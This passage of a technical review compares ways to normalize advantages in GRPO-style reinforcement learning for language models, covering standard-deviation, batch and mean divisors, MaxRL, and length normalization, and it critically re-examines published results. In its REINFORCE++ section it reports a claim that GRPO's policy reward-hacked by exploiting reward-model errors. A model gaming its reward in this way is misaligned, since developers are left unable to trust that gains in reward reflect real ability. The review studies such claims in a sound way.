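The weighting is weaker in small groups because σ is a poor estimate there. A prompt with a 5% success rate has a true standard deviation of 0.22, but a mixed group of eight has a standard deviation of at least 0.33, so the code always divides by too much. That minimum occurs when exactly one response is correct or exactly one is wrong, and 83% of mixed groups at this success rate have exactly one correct response. Silent groups, whose responses all get the same reward, contribute nothing to offset the reduced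 weight. As p approaches 0, the ideal weight 1/√(p(1 − p)) grows without limit, while W(p) approaches √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for eight responses.

Two prompts with the same success rate can also have their advantages scaled differently by chance. Suppose both have p = 0.5, but one yields one correct response out of eight and the other yields four. The code then multiplies the first group's centered advantages by 3.02 and the second group's by 2.

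Many implementations add a small constant ε to σ to avoid dividing by zero when all the rewards in a group are equal. Davis and Recht show that a larger ε brings the objective closer to p.

Bay and Yearick give a simple approximation for the average coefficient:

E[σ] ≈ √(p(1 − p)) · (1 − 1/(8Gp(1 − p)))

The approximation works well for prompts with intermediate success rates and badly at the extremes. At G = 8 and p = 0.05, the average coefficient is 54% of its large-group value, while the approximation gives 67%. The recommended group sizes are based on the exact values. To reach 95% of the large-group value, a prompt with p = 0.5 needs 11 responses and one with p = 0.05 needs 69. These recommendations are useful only for someone who wants the arcsine objective. Small groups are better for someone who wants a high average success rate, because they stay closer to that objective.

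They also estimated how much weight would shift on Big-Math, the collection of mathematics problems with logged solve rates. In the large-group limit, problems with solve rates below 10% or above 90% account for 13.9% of the total coefficient without the division and 24.7% with it. For problems with solve rates between 40% and 60%, their share of the total falls from 22.8% to 17.5%. These figures overstate the effect at common settings, because the shift is considerably smaller with small groups. In a simulation with groups of eight and 6,000 prompts whose starting success rates came from Big-Math, the extreme prompts had 14.3% of the total without the division and 17.0% with it.

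In the same simulation, the hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Each prompt had its own parameter, so improving on one prompt never lowered the success rate on another. The division also makes every update at least twice as large, because σ is never more than 0.5, and larger steps alone could explain part of the gap.

### Checker errors and groups of two

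Adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the GRPO advantages unchanged. Hou uses this to argue that random checker errors have almost no effect on the average update. If a checker reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, the expected reward is 0.9 for a correct response and 0.1 for a wrong one. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.8, and Hou claims that dividing by the group standard deviation restores it exactly.

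The argument is wrong because it uses expected rewards in place of recorded ones. Each recorded reward is still 0 or 1, so σ doesn't shrink by the same factor. At a true success rate of 0.5, the recorded rate is also 0.5, σ stays at 0.5, and in a large group the average update falls by 20%. At a true rate of 0.05, the recorded rate is 0.14, which raises σ from 0.22 to 0.35, and the average update falls by about half. Adam can compensate for a reduction that all prompts share, but not for the extra reduction on hard prompts. Without dividing by σ, both updates would fall by 20%.

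When two responses in a group of two have different rewards, dividing by the standard deviation σ preserves which reward is higher but discards the size of the difference. Centering leaves the responses with plus and minus half the difference, and σ is also half the difference, so the advantages are always +1 and −1. Rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 therefore have the same effect as rewards of 1 and 0. The division discards no information from a checker's 0/1 rewards, because two unequal rewards always differ by 1, but it discards all information in a reward model's scores about how much better one response is. Code that computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in the denominator gets +0.71 and −0.71 instead, which changes only the overall scale.

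### Dividing by the group mean

The calculation that leads to the arcsine also works in reverse. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show how to start from any smooth function F(p) and use the advantage F′(p̂)(R − p̂), where p̂ is the group's mean reward. For groups of eight, four choices give these coefficients on the contrast:

| Divisor of the centered reward | Large-group objective | 1 of 8 correct | 4 of 8 correct | 7 of 8 correct |
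|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | p | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| σ | 2 arcsin √p | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Group mean | log p | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| σ² | log(p/(1 − p)) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) proposes MaxRL, which divides by the group mean instead of the standard deviation. This gives hard prompts the largest coefficients. In groups of eight, the coefficient for a group with one correct response is 1.75 times that for a group with four and seven times that for a group with seven. Each wrong response in a mixed group has an advantage of −1, while a correct response has +7 if it is the only one and +0.14 if it is one of seven.

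MaxRL targets log p, which has a useful expansion:

log p = −Σ (1 − p)^k/k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

The term (1 − p)^k is the probability that k independent attempts all fail. Maximizing log p therefore raises the probability of at least one success in k attempts for every k, with weight 1/k. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes only the k = 1 term, the success rate of a single attempt. The terms with larger k matter most for hard prompts, where several attempts in a row are likely to fail.

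A finite group of responses can't cover the whole series. *RL2ML* (2026) describes the basic MaxRL estimator, which averages ∇log π over the correct responses and skips the prompt if there are none. With G responses, this average is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the first G terms of the series. Davis and Recht had found the same objective for a form of rejection sampling, in which the model trains only on its own correct answers.

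In practice MaxRL also subtracts the group mean to reduce noise. *SERA* (2026) gives the expected update for this version:

(1 − (1 − p)^(G−1)) ∇log p

This is the gradient of the first G − 1 terms, so centering removes one term of the series. With eight responses, the factor in front is 0.99 at p = 0.5 but only 0.30 at p = 0.05. Per unit of success rate, a prompt with p = 0.05 should have ten times the weight of one with p = 0.5, but it has only about three times. That is still much more than the 1.33 times under GRPO. *SERA* proposes to reduce the distortion by generating more responses to hard prompts within the same total budget. The factor reaches 0.9 with 5 responses at p = 0.5 and with 46 at p = 0.05.

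The case for log p is weaker than the name "maximum likelihood" suggests. In supervised learning, maximizing log-probability fits a model to the observed answer. Davis and Recht point out that log p has this interpretation only if a prompt has a single correct response. Mathematics problems usually have one correct final answer but many correct derivations, and the checker accepts them all. Putting so much weight on hard prompts is therefore a practical choice that likelihood theory doesn't settle.

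Developers can also change the weights by changing how often they sample each prompt. Kimi k1.5, a 2025 language model, was trained on prompts sampled in proportion to 1 − p. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that combining this sampling with GRPO's division has the same effect as multiplying GRPO's advantages by 1 − p̂. The coefficient is then largest at a success rate of 25%, which is halfway between the 50% that GRPO weights most and the near-zero rates that MaxRL weights most.

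### A bias or an adaptive step size

Liu and colleagues removed the division in their method Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which also changes how the loss depends on response length. They are right to call the division a bias if the goal is the average success rate, because for groups of four or more the expected update is not the gradient of that average, and collecting more data doesn't remove the discrepancy.

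*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defends the division as a way to adapt the step size to each prompt. The appropriate step size depends on curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Where curvature is high, a long step can overshoot, so standard optimization theory recommends a step size of 1/L when the curvature is at most L. The paper proves that the curvature of prompt i's success rate pᵢ is at most 4X²σᵢ², where X bounds the size of the model's features and σᵢ² = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the true reward variance. Very easy and very hard prompts have low variance, so training can take longer steps on them.

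The argument leads to dividing by the standard deviation σ, rather than by the variance σ² as this bound alone would suggest, because the curvature must be bounded along the whole step, not just at its starting point. Within a distance of σ/X from that point, the curvature is at most 2.5X²σ. A GRPO step with the paper's learning rate of 2/(5X²) covers at most 0.8σ/X, so it stays within that distance.

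The main theorem compares how quickly the gradient must become small. With n prompts, T training steps and an initial success rate of p₀ on the prompt in question, updates without the division satisfy

smallest expected ‖∇Jᵢ‖² over the run ≤ 2n(1 − p₀)X²/T

where Jᵢ is the success rate on prompt i. With the division, the bound is the same expression times C, where C is 2.5 times the average of σ over the run, or of an upper bound on it. Averaged over prompts, GRPO has the better guarantee if C is below 1, which means an average σ below 0.4. A prompt meets this condition on its own if its success rate stays below 20% or above 80%.

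The proof rests on strong assumptions. The policy is log-linear, so each response has a fixed list of features and its log-probability is a weighted sum of them, up to normalization. Each prompt has exactly one correct response. Every step uses one randomly chosen prompt, with its exact gradient and exact σ. The features of different prompts are orthogonal, so training on one prompt doesn't affect the others. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that practical GRPO estimates both the gradient and σ from the same eight or so responses and uses AdamW instead of plain gradient steps, so they don't expect the constants to carry over.

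Weights that favor some prompts do harm only if progress on those prompts makes the model worse at others, as in the example with prompts A and B. The theorem's orthogonality assumption rules this out, so the theorem can't be used to answer Liu and colleagues' objection that GRPO balances competing prompts wrongly. Ge and colleagues measured the gradients of different prompts in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found them nearly orthogonal at the start of training but more strongly coupled later.

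The condition C < 1 is also a poor test of whether each prompt needs its own step size. If every prompt had a success rate of 95%, σ would be 0.22 for all of them and C would be 0.54. GRPO would have the better bound, yet a higher learning rate would have the same effect as dividing by σ. The theorem compares GRPO with a method whose fixed learning rate is set for the worst possible curvature, which is a weaker baseline than a tuned learning rate. A small gradient doesn't guarantee success either, since the gradient is also close to zero on a prompt that the policy almost never solves.

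Curvature and reward variance are related, but only loosely. In the two-response prompt, the second derivative of p is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is zero at p = 0.5, where the upper bound is largest. In their language-model experiments, Ge and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between reward variance and a standard proxy for curvature when they measured both at the same point in training, and no correlation when they measured them at different points. In an earlier abstract of *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, they wrote that normalization consistently improves stability and convergence. They now expect it to help only while the prompts that still produce a gradient differ enough from one another.

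Their revised paper adds a method that needs no orthogonality. IS-GRPO, where IS stands for importance sampling, chooses prompt i with a probability proportional to σᵢ and then divides its gradient by 2σᵢ. The average update is

Σ (σᵢ/Σσⱼ) · ∇Jᵢ/(2σᵢ) = Σ ∇Jᵢ/(2Σσⱼ)

Each σᵢ cancels, so the method follows the gradient of the average success rate, which is the objective Liu and colleagues want. Each chosen prompt still gets a step adapted to its curvature. The guarantee that does not require orthogonality therefore applies to a method without the difficulty bias. Standard GRPO chooses prompts uniformly, so its division by σ does not cancel.

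## Experiments on which standard deviation to use, if any

After subtracting the group mean, training code can divide by the group standard deviation σ, divide by the batch standard deviation, or leave the advantages undivided. With 0/1 rewards and groups of eight, the choice shouldn't matter much. Ge and colleagues point out that in this case dividing by σ changes the relative weight of two mixed groups by a factor of at most 1.5.

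Dividing by the batch standard deviation doesn't change the relative weights at all, because all prompts in a step share one divisor, s. For centered 0/1 rewards, its square is the average of the group variances:

s² = average of k(G − k)/G² over the groups in the batch

Silent groups have a variance of zero, so s falls as more groups become silent. Suppose the mixed groups have an average variance of 0.2. If half of all groups are silent, s is 0.32 and the code multiplies every centered reward by 3.2. If 90% are silent, s is 0.14 and the multiplier is 7.1. If the code drops silent groups before computing s, the multiplier is 2.2 in both cases.

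Comparing σ with s therefore mainly tests the difficulty weighting, while comparing s with no division tests only the step size, which Adam mostly adjusts for.

### Large runs with little difference

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) tested all three options on an 8-billion-parameter model and about 53,000 mathematics problems. Each update used 48 prompts, with 16 responses per prompt. The three performed about the same. Khatri and colleagues chose the batch standard deviation for their final recipe, ScaleRL, because they considered it theoretically sound and marginally better.

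They judged each method by fitting an S-shaped curve to its pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems. The curve estimates the pass rate's ceiling and how quickly training approaches it. Based on three repeats of the final recipe, the ceiling's error margin was ±0.02, so a marginal difference could easily be noise. Other choices had much larger effects. In the same early round of tests, computing the model's last layer in 32-bit precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

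Khatri and colleagues then reverted one choice at a time in the full recipe, with 16,000 GPU-hours per run. For normalization, this meant going back to σ. Most of the altered runs reached similar ceilings and differed mainly in how efficiently they reached them. They also varied the group size from 8 to 32 with the total number of responses fixed, which left the curves essentially unchanged. Because ScaleRL divides by s, we can't infer from that result whether group size matters under σ.

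*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, describes a similar recipe. Mistral subtracts the group mean from each reward, then subtracts the minibatch mean of these centered rewards and divides by their standard deviation. The second subtraction has no effect if the minibatch contains only complete groups, because the centered rewards in each group add up to zero. Mistral compared this method with dividing by σ and with no normalization, and found no significant effect on benchmark results or on how fast responses grew longer. It used the minibatch version for all its experiments.

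Both projects removed many of the prompts for which the choice matters most. Before training, Mistral sampled 16 solutions to each mathematics problem and removed the problems that its model never solved or solved too easily. It did this twice, with a stronger model the second time, and kept 38,000 of 501,000 problems. ScaleRL permanently drops a prompt once its pass rate reaches 90%. When most of the remaining prompts have intermediate success rates, σ is similar across them, so dividing by it is close to dividing by a constant. The null results are therefore good evidence for filtered data but weaker evidence for a dataset with many very easy and very hard prompts.

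### A lead for the group standard deviation

The best evidence for using σ comes from the experiments that accompany Ge and colleagues' curvature argument. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, split into 4,695 easy and 1,909 hard ones. They trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA), with eight responses per prompt, 500 iterations and three seeds. All three options subtracted the group mean. The table gives the final accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across seeds.

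| Divisor | GSM8K, easy | GSM8K, hard | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation | 97.2 ± 0.4 | 87.1 ± 1.2 | 58.3 ± 0.9 |
| Batch standard deviation | 96.1 ± 0.5 | 85.3 ± 1.3 | 55.7 ± 1.1 |
| None | 95.1 ± 0.6 | 84.2 ± 1.5 | 54.1 ± 1.3 |

Dividing by σ beat dividing by s by 1.1, 1.8 and 2.6 percentage points. With three seeds per option, these leads are about 3.0, 1.8 and 3.2 standard errors. The second lead, on the hard GSM8K problems, could therefore be chance, but the other two probably aren't.

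An untuned learning rate doesn't explain the ranking either. Ge and colleagues tried five learning rates for each option and reported results for all three at the rate that worked best for no division, but no division still finished last. They say the results were qualitatively similar when each option used its own best rate.

The difficulty weighting can't account for all of σ's lead over no division. Dividing by s gives prompts the same relative weights as no division, yet it scored 1.0 to 1.6 points higher, which is 38% to 48% of σ's lead. This may be due to how slowly Adam's average of squared gradients changes. With the setting used here, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 updates, which is about the length of the whole run. If gradients shrink as the model solves more prompts, Adam keeps dividing by an average that includes the larger early ones, and the steps get smaller. Dividing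 by s counteracts this because s shrinks too.

The gap also changed during training. Accuracies on the hard problems overlapped for the first 100 iterations, but by iteration 300 they were about 85% with σ, 80% with s and 78% with no division. The lead of σ over no division then narrowed from about 7 points to 2.9. In this experiment, dividing by σ sped up training more than it raised final accuracy, which fits Khatri and colleagues' finding that normalization mainly affects efficiency.

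Ge and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, again with eight responses per prompt. They trained on the harder levels of the MATH dataset and tested on AMC, a set of competition problems. After 400 iterations, dividing by σ scored about 2 points higher than dividing by s and about 6 points higher than not dividing. But they ran each option with only one seed, the benchmark is small, and they rely only on the order of the three curves over the last 150 iterations.

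The other 7B experiment used three seeds and 256 training prompts from all levels of MATH. The model could solve 68% of these prompts before training. Averaged over three late checkpoints, accuracy on the training prompts was 86.1% with no division, 85.9% with σ and 85.4% with s. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.6 points for each option, so there is no clear difference. The ranking also depends on the choice of checkpoint, since σ was ahead of no division by 0.8 points at the last checkpoint alone.

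Ge and colleagues explain this by noting that the few prompts still producing a gradient had similar success rates. This is plausible, but the 7B experiments also differed from the 1.5B ones in data, batch size and learning rate. IS-GRPO, which samples prompts in proportion to σ and so stops drawing the solved ones, reached 87.1% in the same experiment. Its lead over using no divisor is about two standard errors. If the lead is real, the choice of prompts mattered more in this experiment than the choice of divisor.

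### A lead for the batch standard deviation

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, reached the opposite conclusion with models of similar size. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 mathematics problems. Each batch contained 128 prompts, with eight responses to each. The easy set came from GSM8K and the easiest level of MATH, and the hard set came from DeepMath-103k. They tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks.

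With the group mean as the baseline, dividing by s gave clearly higher accuracy than dividing by σ on both base models. The study plots the accuracy curves but doesn't give the size of the gap. The shaded bands show how much accuracy fluctuated during training, so they don't indicate how much it would vary between seeds.

A separate experiment took a method that subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation, and removed the division. On easy data, training was more stable and more effective without it. On hard data, where rewards stayed more varied, removing it made little difference. Liu, Liu and colleagues connect the instability seen with division to the difficulty bias that the Dr. GRPO study attributed to σ. However, all prompts in a batch shared one divisor, so removing it couldn't have changed their relative weights. The result is instead evidence about step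 size. If 95% of the responses in a batch are correct, the standard deviation of the raw rewards is 0.22, and dividing by it multiplies the advantages by 4.6.

This makes it harder to accept the explanation *Tricks or Traps?* gives for the success of s, which is that s is larger than σ and so makes gradients smaller. In any mixed group of eight, σ is at least 0.33. The batch standard deviation is larger when computed from raw rewards than from centered ones, but even then it falls below 0.33 once more than seven eighths of the responses are correct. Above that success rate, dividing by the batch standard deviation makes advantages larger than dividing by σ would in any mixed group. The batch option may still have trained better on easy data, but not because its advantages were smaller.

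The common claim that σ makes advantages explode when rewards in a group are nearly equal also needs qualifying. If one reward lies a distance d from the group mean, the other G − 1 rewards must together lie the same distance on the other side. The variance is then at least d²/(G − 1), so

|R − R̄|/σ ≤ √(G − 1)

Dividing by σ keeps every advantage in a group of eight between −2.65 and 2.65, whatever the rewards are. It can turn a trivial difference in score into an advantage as large as 2.65, but 0/1 rewards have no trivial differences. Dividing by s sets no such limit within a group. In the earlier example with 90% silent groups, one wrong response among eight gets an advantage of −0.875 × 7.1 ≈ −6.2.

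*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence for s. The paper proposes two methods based on batch statistics. One of them, REINFORCE++ with baseline, subtracts the group mean and then normalizes over the batch. It was tested on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 base model trained to solve mathematics problems by running Python code. The training data came from two public collections, and each score is the average accuracy over 32 attempts per problem.

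| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | HMMT 2024 | CMIMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ with baseline | 30.83 | 27.18 | 17.91 | 18.95 | 25.62 | 24.10 |
| GRPO | 31.66 | 21.87 | 16.97 | 17.70 | 24.68 | 22.58 |
| PPO | 30.20 | 21.66 | 15.00 | 18.43 | 23.95 | 21.85 |

The 1.52-point lead over GRPO comes mostly from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems and where the gap is 5.31 points. On the other four benchmarks the average lead is 0.58 points, and GRPO is ahead on one of them. Making 32 attempts per problem reduces sampling noise, but it doesn't measure how much the result would vary if training were repeated. Hu and colleagues report no seeds or error bars.

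The new method also changes the KL penalty, so some or all of the 1.52 points could come from that change rather than from the divisor. The new penalty adds half the squared log-ratio, ½(log π − log π_ref)², to the loss. When responses come from the current policy, this term has the same gradient as the divergence from π to π_ref. GRPO's usual penalty has the gradient of the divergence from π_ref to π, and it can be very noisy when the policy gives a response a much lower probability than the reference model does.

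*REINFORCE++* cites *Tricks or Traps?* as third-party support for its method, but Jian Hu, the first author of *REINFORCE++*, also co-wrote *Tricks or Traps?*. It also cites ScaleRL, but there Khatri and colleagues describe all three options as performing similarly. DLER, which it cites too, reportedly found that when the training code cut off long responses, accuracy declined if training used σ but stayed stable if it used batch statistics.

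### Tests that also change the baseline

Plain REINFORCE++ works with a single response per prompt, so it has no group mean to subtract. It puts the KL penalty in the reward, and the advantage at token t is the response's score minus the penalty from that token to the end:

A_t = r(x, y) − β Σ KL_i, with the sum over i from t to the last token

The code then subtracts the batch mean of these advantages and divides by their standard deviation. This method differs from GRPO in its baseline, its divisor and where it applies the KL penalty, so comparing the two can't show which divisor is better. The comparison does test whether a simple method without groups can compete with GRPO.

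Hu and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, using a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on about 700,000 preference pairs. They scored the resulting models on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts.

| Method | Responses per prompt | Score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | 46.7 | 832 |
| GRPO | 4 | 46.8 | 860 |
| RLOO | 4 | 44.6 | 866 |
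| ReMax | 1, plus 1 greedy | 45.1 | 805 |

REINFORCE++ and GRPO are tied. Hu and colleagues emphasize the score per token, where REINFORCE++ leads GRPO by 3%, but ReMax nearly matches REINFORCE++ on that measure. The differences of about 2 points from RLOO and ReMax are hard to interpret without repeated runs. Neither RLOO nor ReMax divides by σ, and RLOO was 2.2 points behind GRPO, so the table doesn't show that dividing by σ does harm.

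In the training curves, GRPO's reward and its KL divergence from the reference model both rose faster than those of REINFORCE++, which gained reward more steadily and stayed much closer to the reference. Hu and colleagues interpret GRPO's curve as reward hacking, with the policy exploiting errors in the reward model. But dividing by a σ below 1 also weakens GRPO's separate KL penalty relative to the reward, which doesn't happen in REINFORCE++. Separating these two explanations would require comparing the policies at the same KL divergence. The final scores of 46.7 and 46.8 give no sign that hacking made GRPO's responses worse.

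The REINFORCE++ paper's most striking result comes from training on just the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and testing on AIME 2025. In this test and the next two, REINFORCE++ sampled several responses per prompt but still normalized over the whole batch.

| Method | AIME 2024 (training), one attempt | AIME 2025 (test), one attempt | AIME 2025 (test), 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
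| REINFORCE++ | 71.0 | 2.5 | 40.0 |

The last column gives the percentage of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. Hu and colleagues call GRPO's result catastrophic overfitting, but its test scores look like fractions reported as percentages. With 30 problems, the lowest possible score above zero in that column is one in 30, or 3.3%, so GRPO's score of 0.4% is impossible. Read as a fraction, 0.4 is 40%, the same score as REINFORCE++. REINFORCE++'s other score, 2.5%, would be 0.0 if written as a fraction and rounded to one decimal place. The two methods may therefore have had nearly the same test results.

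The REINFORCE++ row is also odd. A success rate of 2.5% over 480 attempts means 12 correct answers, and 40% of the problems is 12 problems, so each correct answer would have to come from a different problem. That is unlikely when some problems are much easier than others. Unless Hu and colleagues used more attempts than the table indicates, at least one of these numbers is probably wrong. Even if the numbers are right, the test compares a policy that had nearly memorized its training problems with one that had not. Stopping both at the same training accuracy would be fairer.

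*REINFORCE++* reports two further tests whose numbers don't have this problem. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, REINFORCE++ averaged 62.1 and GRPO 55.7. GRPO was competitive on puzzles with two or three people but did much worse on those with eight. When a Qwen2.5-Math base model was trained on MATH problems, REINFORCE++ did slightly better on AIME 2024 (21.04 against 18.96) and AMC 2023 (60.47 against 59.22), while GRPO did slightly better on MATH-500 (73.0 against 72.0). The gap on the puzzles is too large to dismiss, but it can't be attributed to the batch standard deviation because the two methods didn't share the group mean as a baseline.

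Hu and colleagues also prove that dividing by σ biases the advantage when rewards are normally distributed. With 0/1 rewards, this bias is the difficulty weighting. In the puzzle results, GRPO was weakest on the hardest problems, although its weighting favors hard prompts over intermediate ones. Another factor must have affected these results, such as the different baseline or poor transfer to puzzles larger than those in training.

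### One divisor per difficulty level, or a fixed one

A divisor can also lie between σ and s. *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* (2026, ICML) introduces Durian, a method for models that reason about images. Durian sorts samples into difficulty levels by the visual complexity of the image and the model's confidence in its answer. Samples at the same level share one standard deviation, and the method keeps GRPO's comparisons within each group.

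Durian's stated aim is to stop nearly uniform groups from having too much influence, but whether it does so depends on how it sorts the prompts. Suppose the levels matched success rates exactly, with only p = 0.05 prompts in one level and only p = 0.5 prompts in another. With many prompts in each, the shared standard deviations would be about 0.22 and 0.5, so Durian would give the hard prompts' advantages 2.3 times as much weight as the others'. With separate groups of eight, the average weights differ by a factor of only 1.33. Perfect sorting would therefore strengthen the difficulty weighting, because a shared estimate avoids the error that weakens it in small groups. If the levels had little to do with success rates, Durian would behave like the batch standard deviation.

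The summary for a general audience describes the reported average gain of 11.3% as an improvement to an open vision-language model over five benchmarks. The gain therefore appears to be measured against the model before reinforcement learning, and ordinary GRPO might have achieved most of it. The same summary attributes the instability to questions where all attempts are right or all are wrong. With 0/1 rewards, the attempts in those groups have zero advantage, so the concern applies only to nearly uniform groups or to rewards with finer gradations.

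Some developers don't divide by a standard deviation at all. *CUA-Gym* (2026) trained computer-use agents based on Qwen3.5 models with up to 397 billion parameters. It used 16 attempts per task and subtracted the group mean without dividing by σ, on the grounds that dividing amplifies noise in groups with nearly uniform rewards. Its rewards, which give credit for partial progress, already have a fixed scale of 0 to 1. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also dropped σ for graded rewards and reports faster improvement and a higher peak reward. However, it also multiplied the centered rewards by 6, which is equivalent to dividing by a constant of about 0.17, so the larger scale may have contributed.

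### Why the results disagree

The studies agree more than their recommendations suggest. When σ and s were compared with the group mean as the shared baseline, and the papers give numbers for repeated runs, the final scores were within 3 points of each other. The larger gaps came from single runs, intermediate checkpoints or comparisons that also changed the baseline. None of these experiments shows that training needs σ or that σ reliably makes it fail.

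The sharpest conflict is between Ge and colleagues, who found that σ performed better at 1.5 billion parameters, and *Tricks or Traps?*, which found that s performed better at 4 and 8 billion. Both used Qwen models, mathematics problems and groups of eight, so group size can't explain the conflict. They differed in the starting models, the data, the learning rate and the share of weights they trained. The difficulty weighting could also help in one setting and hurt in another, because extra weight on hard prompts is useful only if the model can learn from them and doesn't get worse at the rest. Testing this would require success rates for easy, intermediate and hard prompts under each divisor, measured several times during training, because an average benchmark score can't show it.

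Differences in accuracy between divisors may also come from the learning rate. In Hou's experiments with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on GSM8K, accuracy after 80 steps was 52.6% at a learning rate of 0.00001, 45.4% at about a third of that rate and 37.2% at three times that rate. These losses of 7 and 15 points are far larger than the usual gaps between divisors. Adam cancels most of the change in scale from switching divisors, but the remainder could still produce a gap of 1 or 2 points if every option runs at the same learning rate. Ge and colleagues' learning-rate sweep at 1.5 billion parameters is therefore an important strength of their study, whereas *Tricks or Traps?* used one rate throughout.

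Hou also compared four variants of GRPO, with eight responses per prompt and two seeds each. Dr. GRPO, which drops σ, reached 52.9% and 54.4%, compared with 52.6% for a single seed of standard GRPO. This lead of 0.3 to 1.8 points is about as large as seed noise, since two seeds of the same variant differed by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Dr. GRPO also changes how the loss treats response length, so the lead might not come from dropping σ. The variants' averages ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, a spread more than twice the largest difference between two seeds, so Hou's conclusion that all the variants are within seed noise is too strong. But some of these variants change the baseline or divide by the group mean, so the spread isn't evidence for or against σ.

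Two or three seeds are too few for effects of this size. A common rule of thumb is that each option needs 16(σ/δ)² runs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, where σ is the standard deviation across seeds and δ is the true difference. With the standard deviation of 1.2 points Ge and colleagues found on hard GSM8K problems, detecting a 1-point difference would take about 23 runs per option. With the 0.6 points from their 7B experiment, it would take about six. Runs of 16,000 GPU-hours are too large to repeat that often, so small models will have to provide most of the evidence on differences of a point or less.

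## Response length and the normalization of the loss

Dr. GRPO drops the division by σ and also stops dividing each response's loss by its length. Dividing by σ reweights prompts, while dividing by length changes the relative weight of responses to the same prompt.

Response length matters because the code computes a loss term for each token, using the same advantage Aᵢ for every token of response i, and then combines these terms into one number.

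### Three ways to combine the token losses

Write Tᵢ for the number of tokens in response i, and gᵢ for ∇log π(yᵢ|x), which is the sum of the gradients of its tokens. Before any clipping, the three common rules give these updates for one group:

GRPO: (1/G) Σ (1/Tᵢ) Aᵢ gᵢ

DAPO: (1/ΣTⱼ) Σ Aᵢ gᵢ

Dr. GRPO: (1/(GM)) Σ Aᵢ gᵢ

GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO all scale the loss by 1/G. GRPO averages over the tokens of each response and then over the responses, so it also divides each response's term by its own length. DAPO averages over all the tokens at once, which divides each term by the average length in the group. Dr. GRPO divides each term by a constant M throughout training, such as the maximum response length.

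The table uses four responses to one prompt, two correct and two wrong, with M = 1,000. To isolate the effect of length, it sets the advantages to +1 and −1 for all three rules and omits the factor 1/G.

| Response | GRPO, weight per token | DAPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +0.0100 | +0.0018 | +0.0010 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +0.0010 | +0.0018 | +0.0010 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.0100 | −0.0018 | −0.0010 |
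| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.0010 | −0.0018 | −0.0010 |

Under GRPO, each token in the short wrong answer gets ten times the penalty of a token in the long one, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among correct answers, tokens in shorter answers get a larger boost. Liu and colleagues call this the response-level length bias.

The bias doesn't by itself make responses longer on average. If the four responses are equally likely and the policy can adjust each one separately, the short correct answer gains the probability that the short wrong answer loses, and likewise for the two long answers. Correct answers get shorter on average and wrong answers get longer, but the average over all responses stays the same. It grows only if there is another factor, such as longer answers being correct more often.

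The effect of DAPO's rule depends on which tokens the code counts. If the code divides the loss by the token total for the whole batch, all prompts share one divisor, and the rule differs from Dr. GRPO mainly in step size. If it divides by each group's total, prompts with long responses get less weight.

### Subtracting a baseline is no longer neutral

Dividing by length also breaks the proof that a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged. For one prompt and a fixed baseline b, the expected update with length division is

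E[((R − b)/T) g] = ∇E[R/T] − b ∇E[1/T]

The average of 1/T depends on the policy, so the last term is generally not zero. Subtracting a positive baseline pushes the policy toward longer responses, which have a smaller 1/T, while the first term favors short correct answers. *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (Schwab, 2026) analyzes this update when the baseline is the policy's expected reward. The update isn't the gradient of any single objective, except in special cases such as equal response lengths. By contrast, dividing by σ at least maximizes a known function of the success rate when groups are large.

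The per-prompt offset also becomes more than noise if the code combines a batch-mean baseline with a loss averaged over each response's tokens. Schwab shows that the expected update then changes by the average over prompts of

(c(x) − c̄) ∇E[1/T | x]

where c(x) is the offset and c̄ its average. Prompts with a high offset get a push toward shorter responses, and those with a low offset get a push toward longer ones. Subtracting the group mean removes this effect, because the offset cancels before the division by length.

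### The Dr. GRPO experiments

Liu and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model on questions from the MATH dataset, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO, and tested the resulting models on five mathematics benchmarks. Under both methods, responses grew longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On the benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same. Liu and colleagues show these results as curves and give few numbers.

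The pattern was similar with Llama-3.2-3B. With GRPO, both accuracy and response length rose, which could look like the model learning to reason at length. Much of the increase in length went away with Dr. GRPO.

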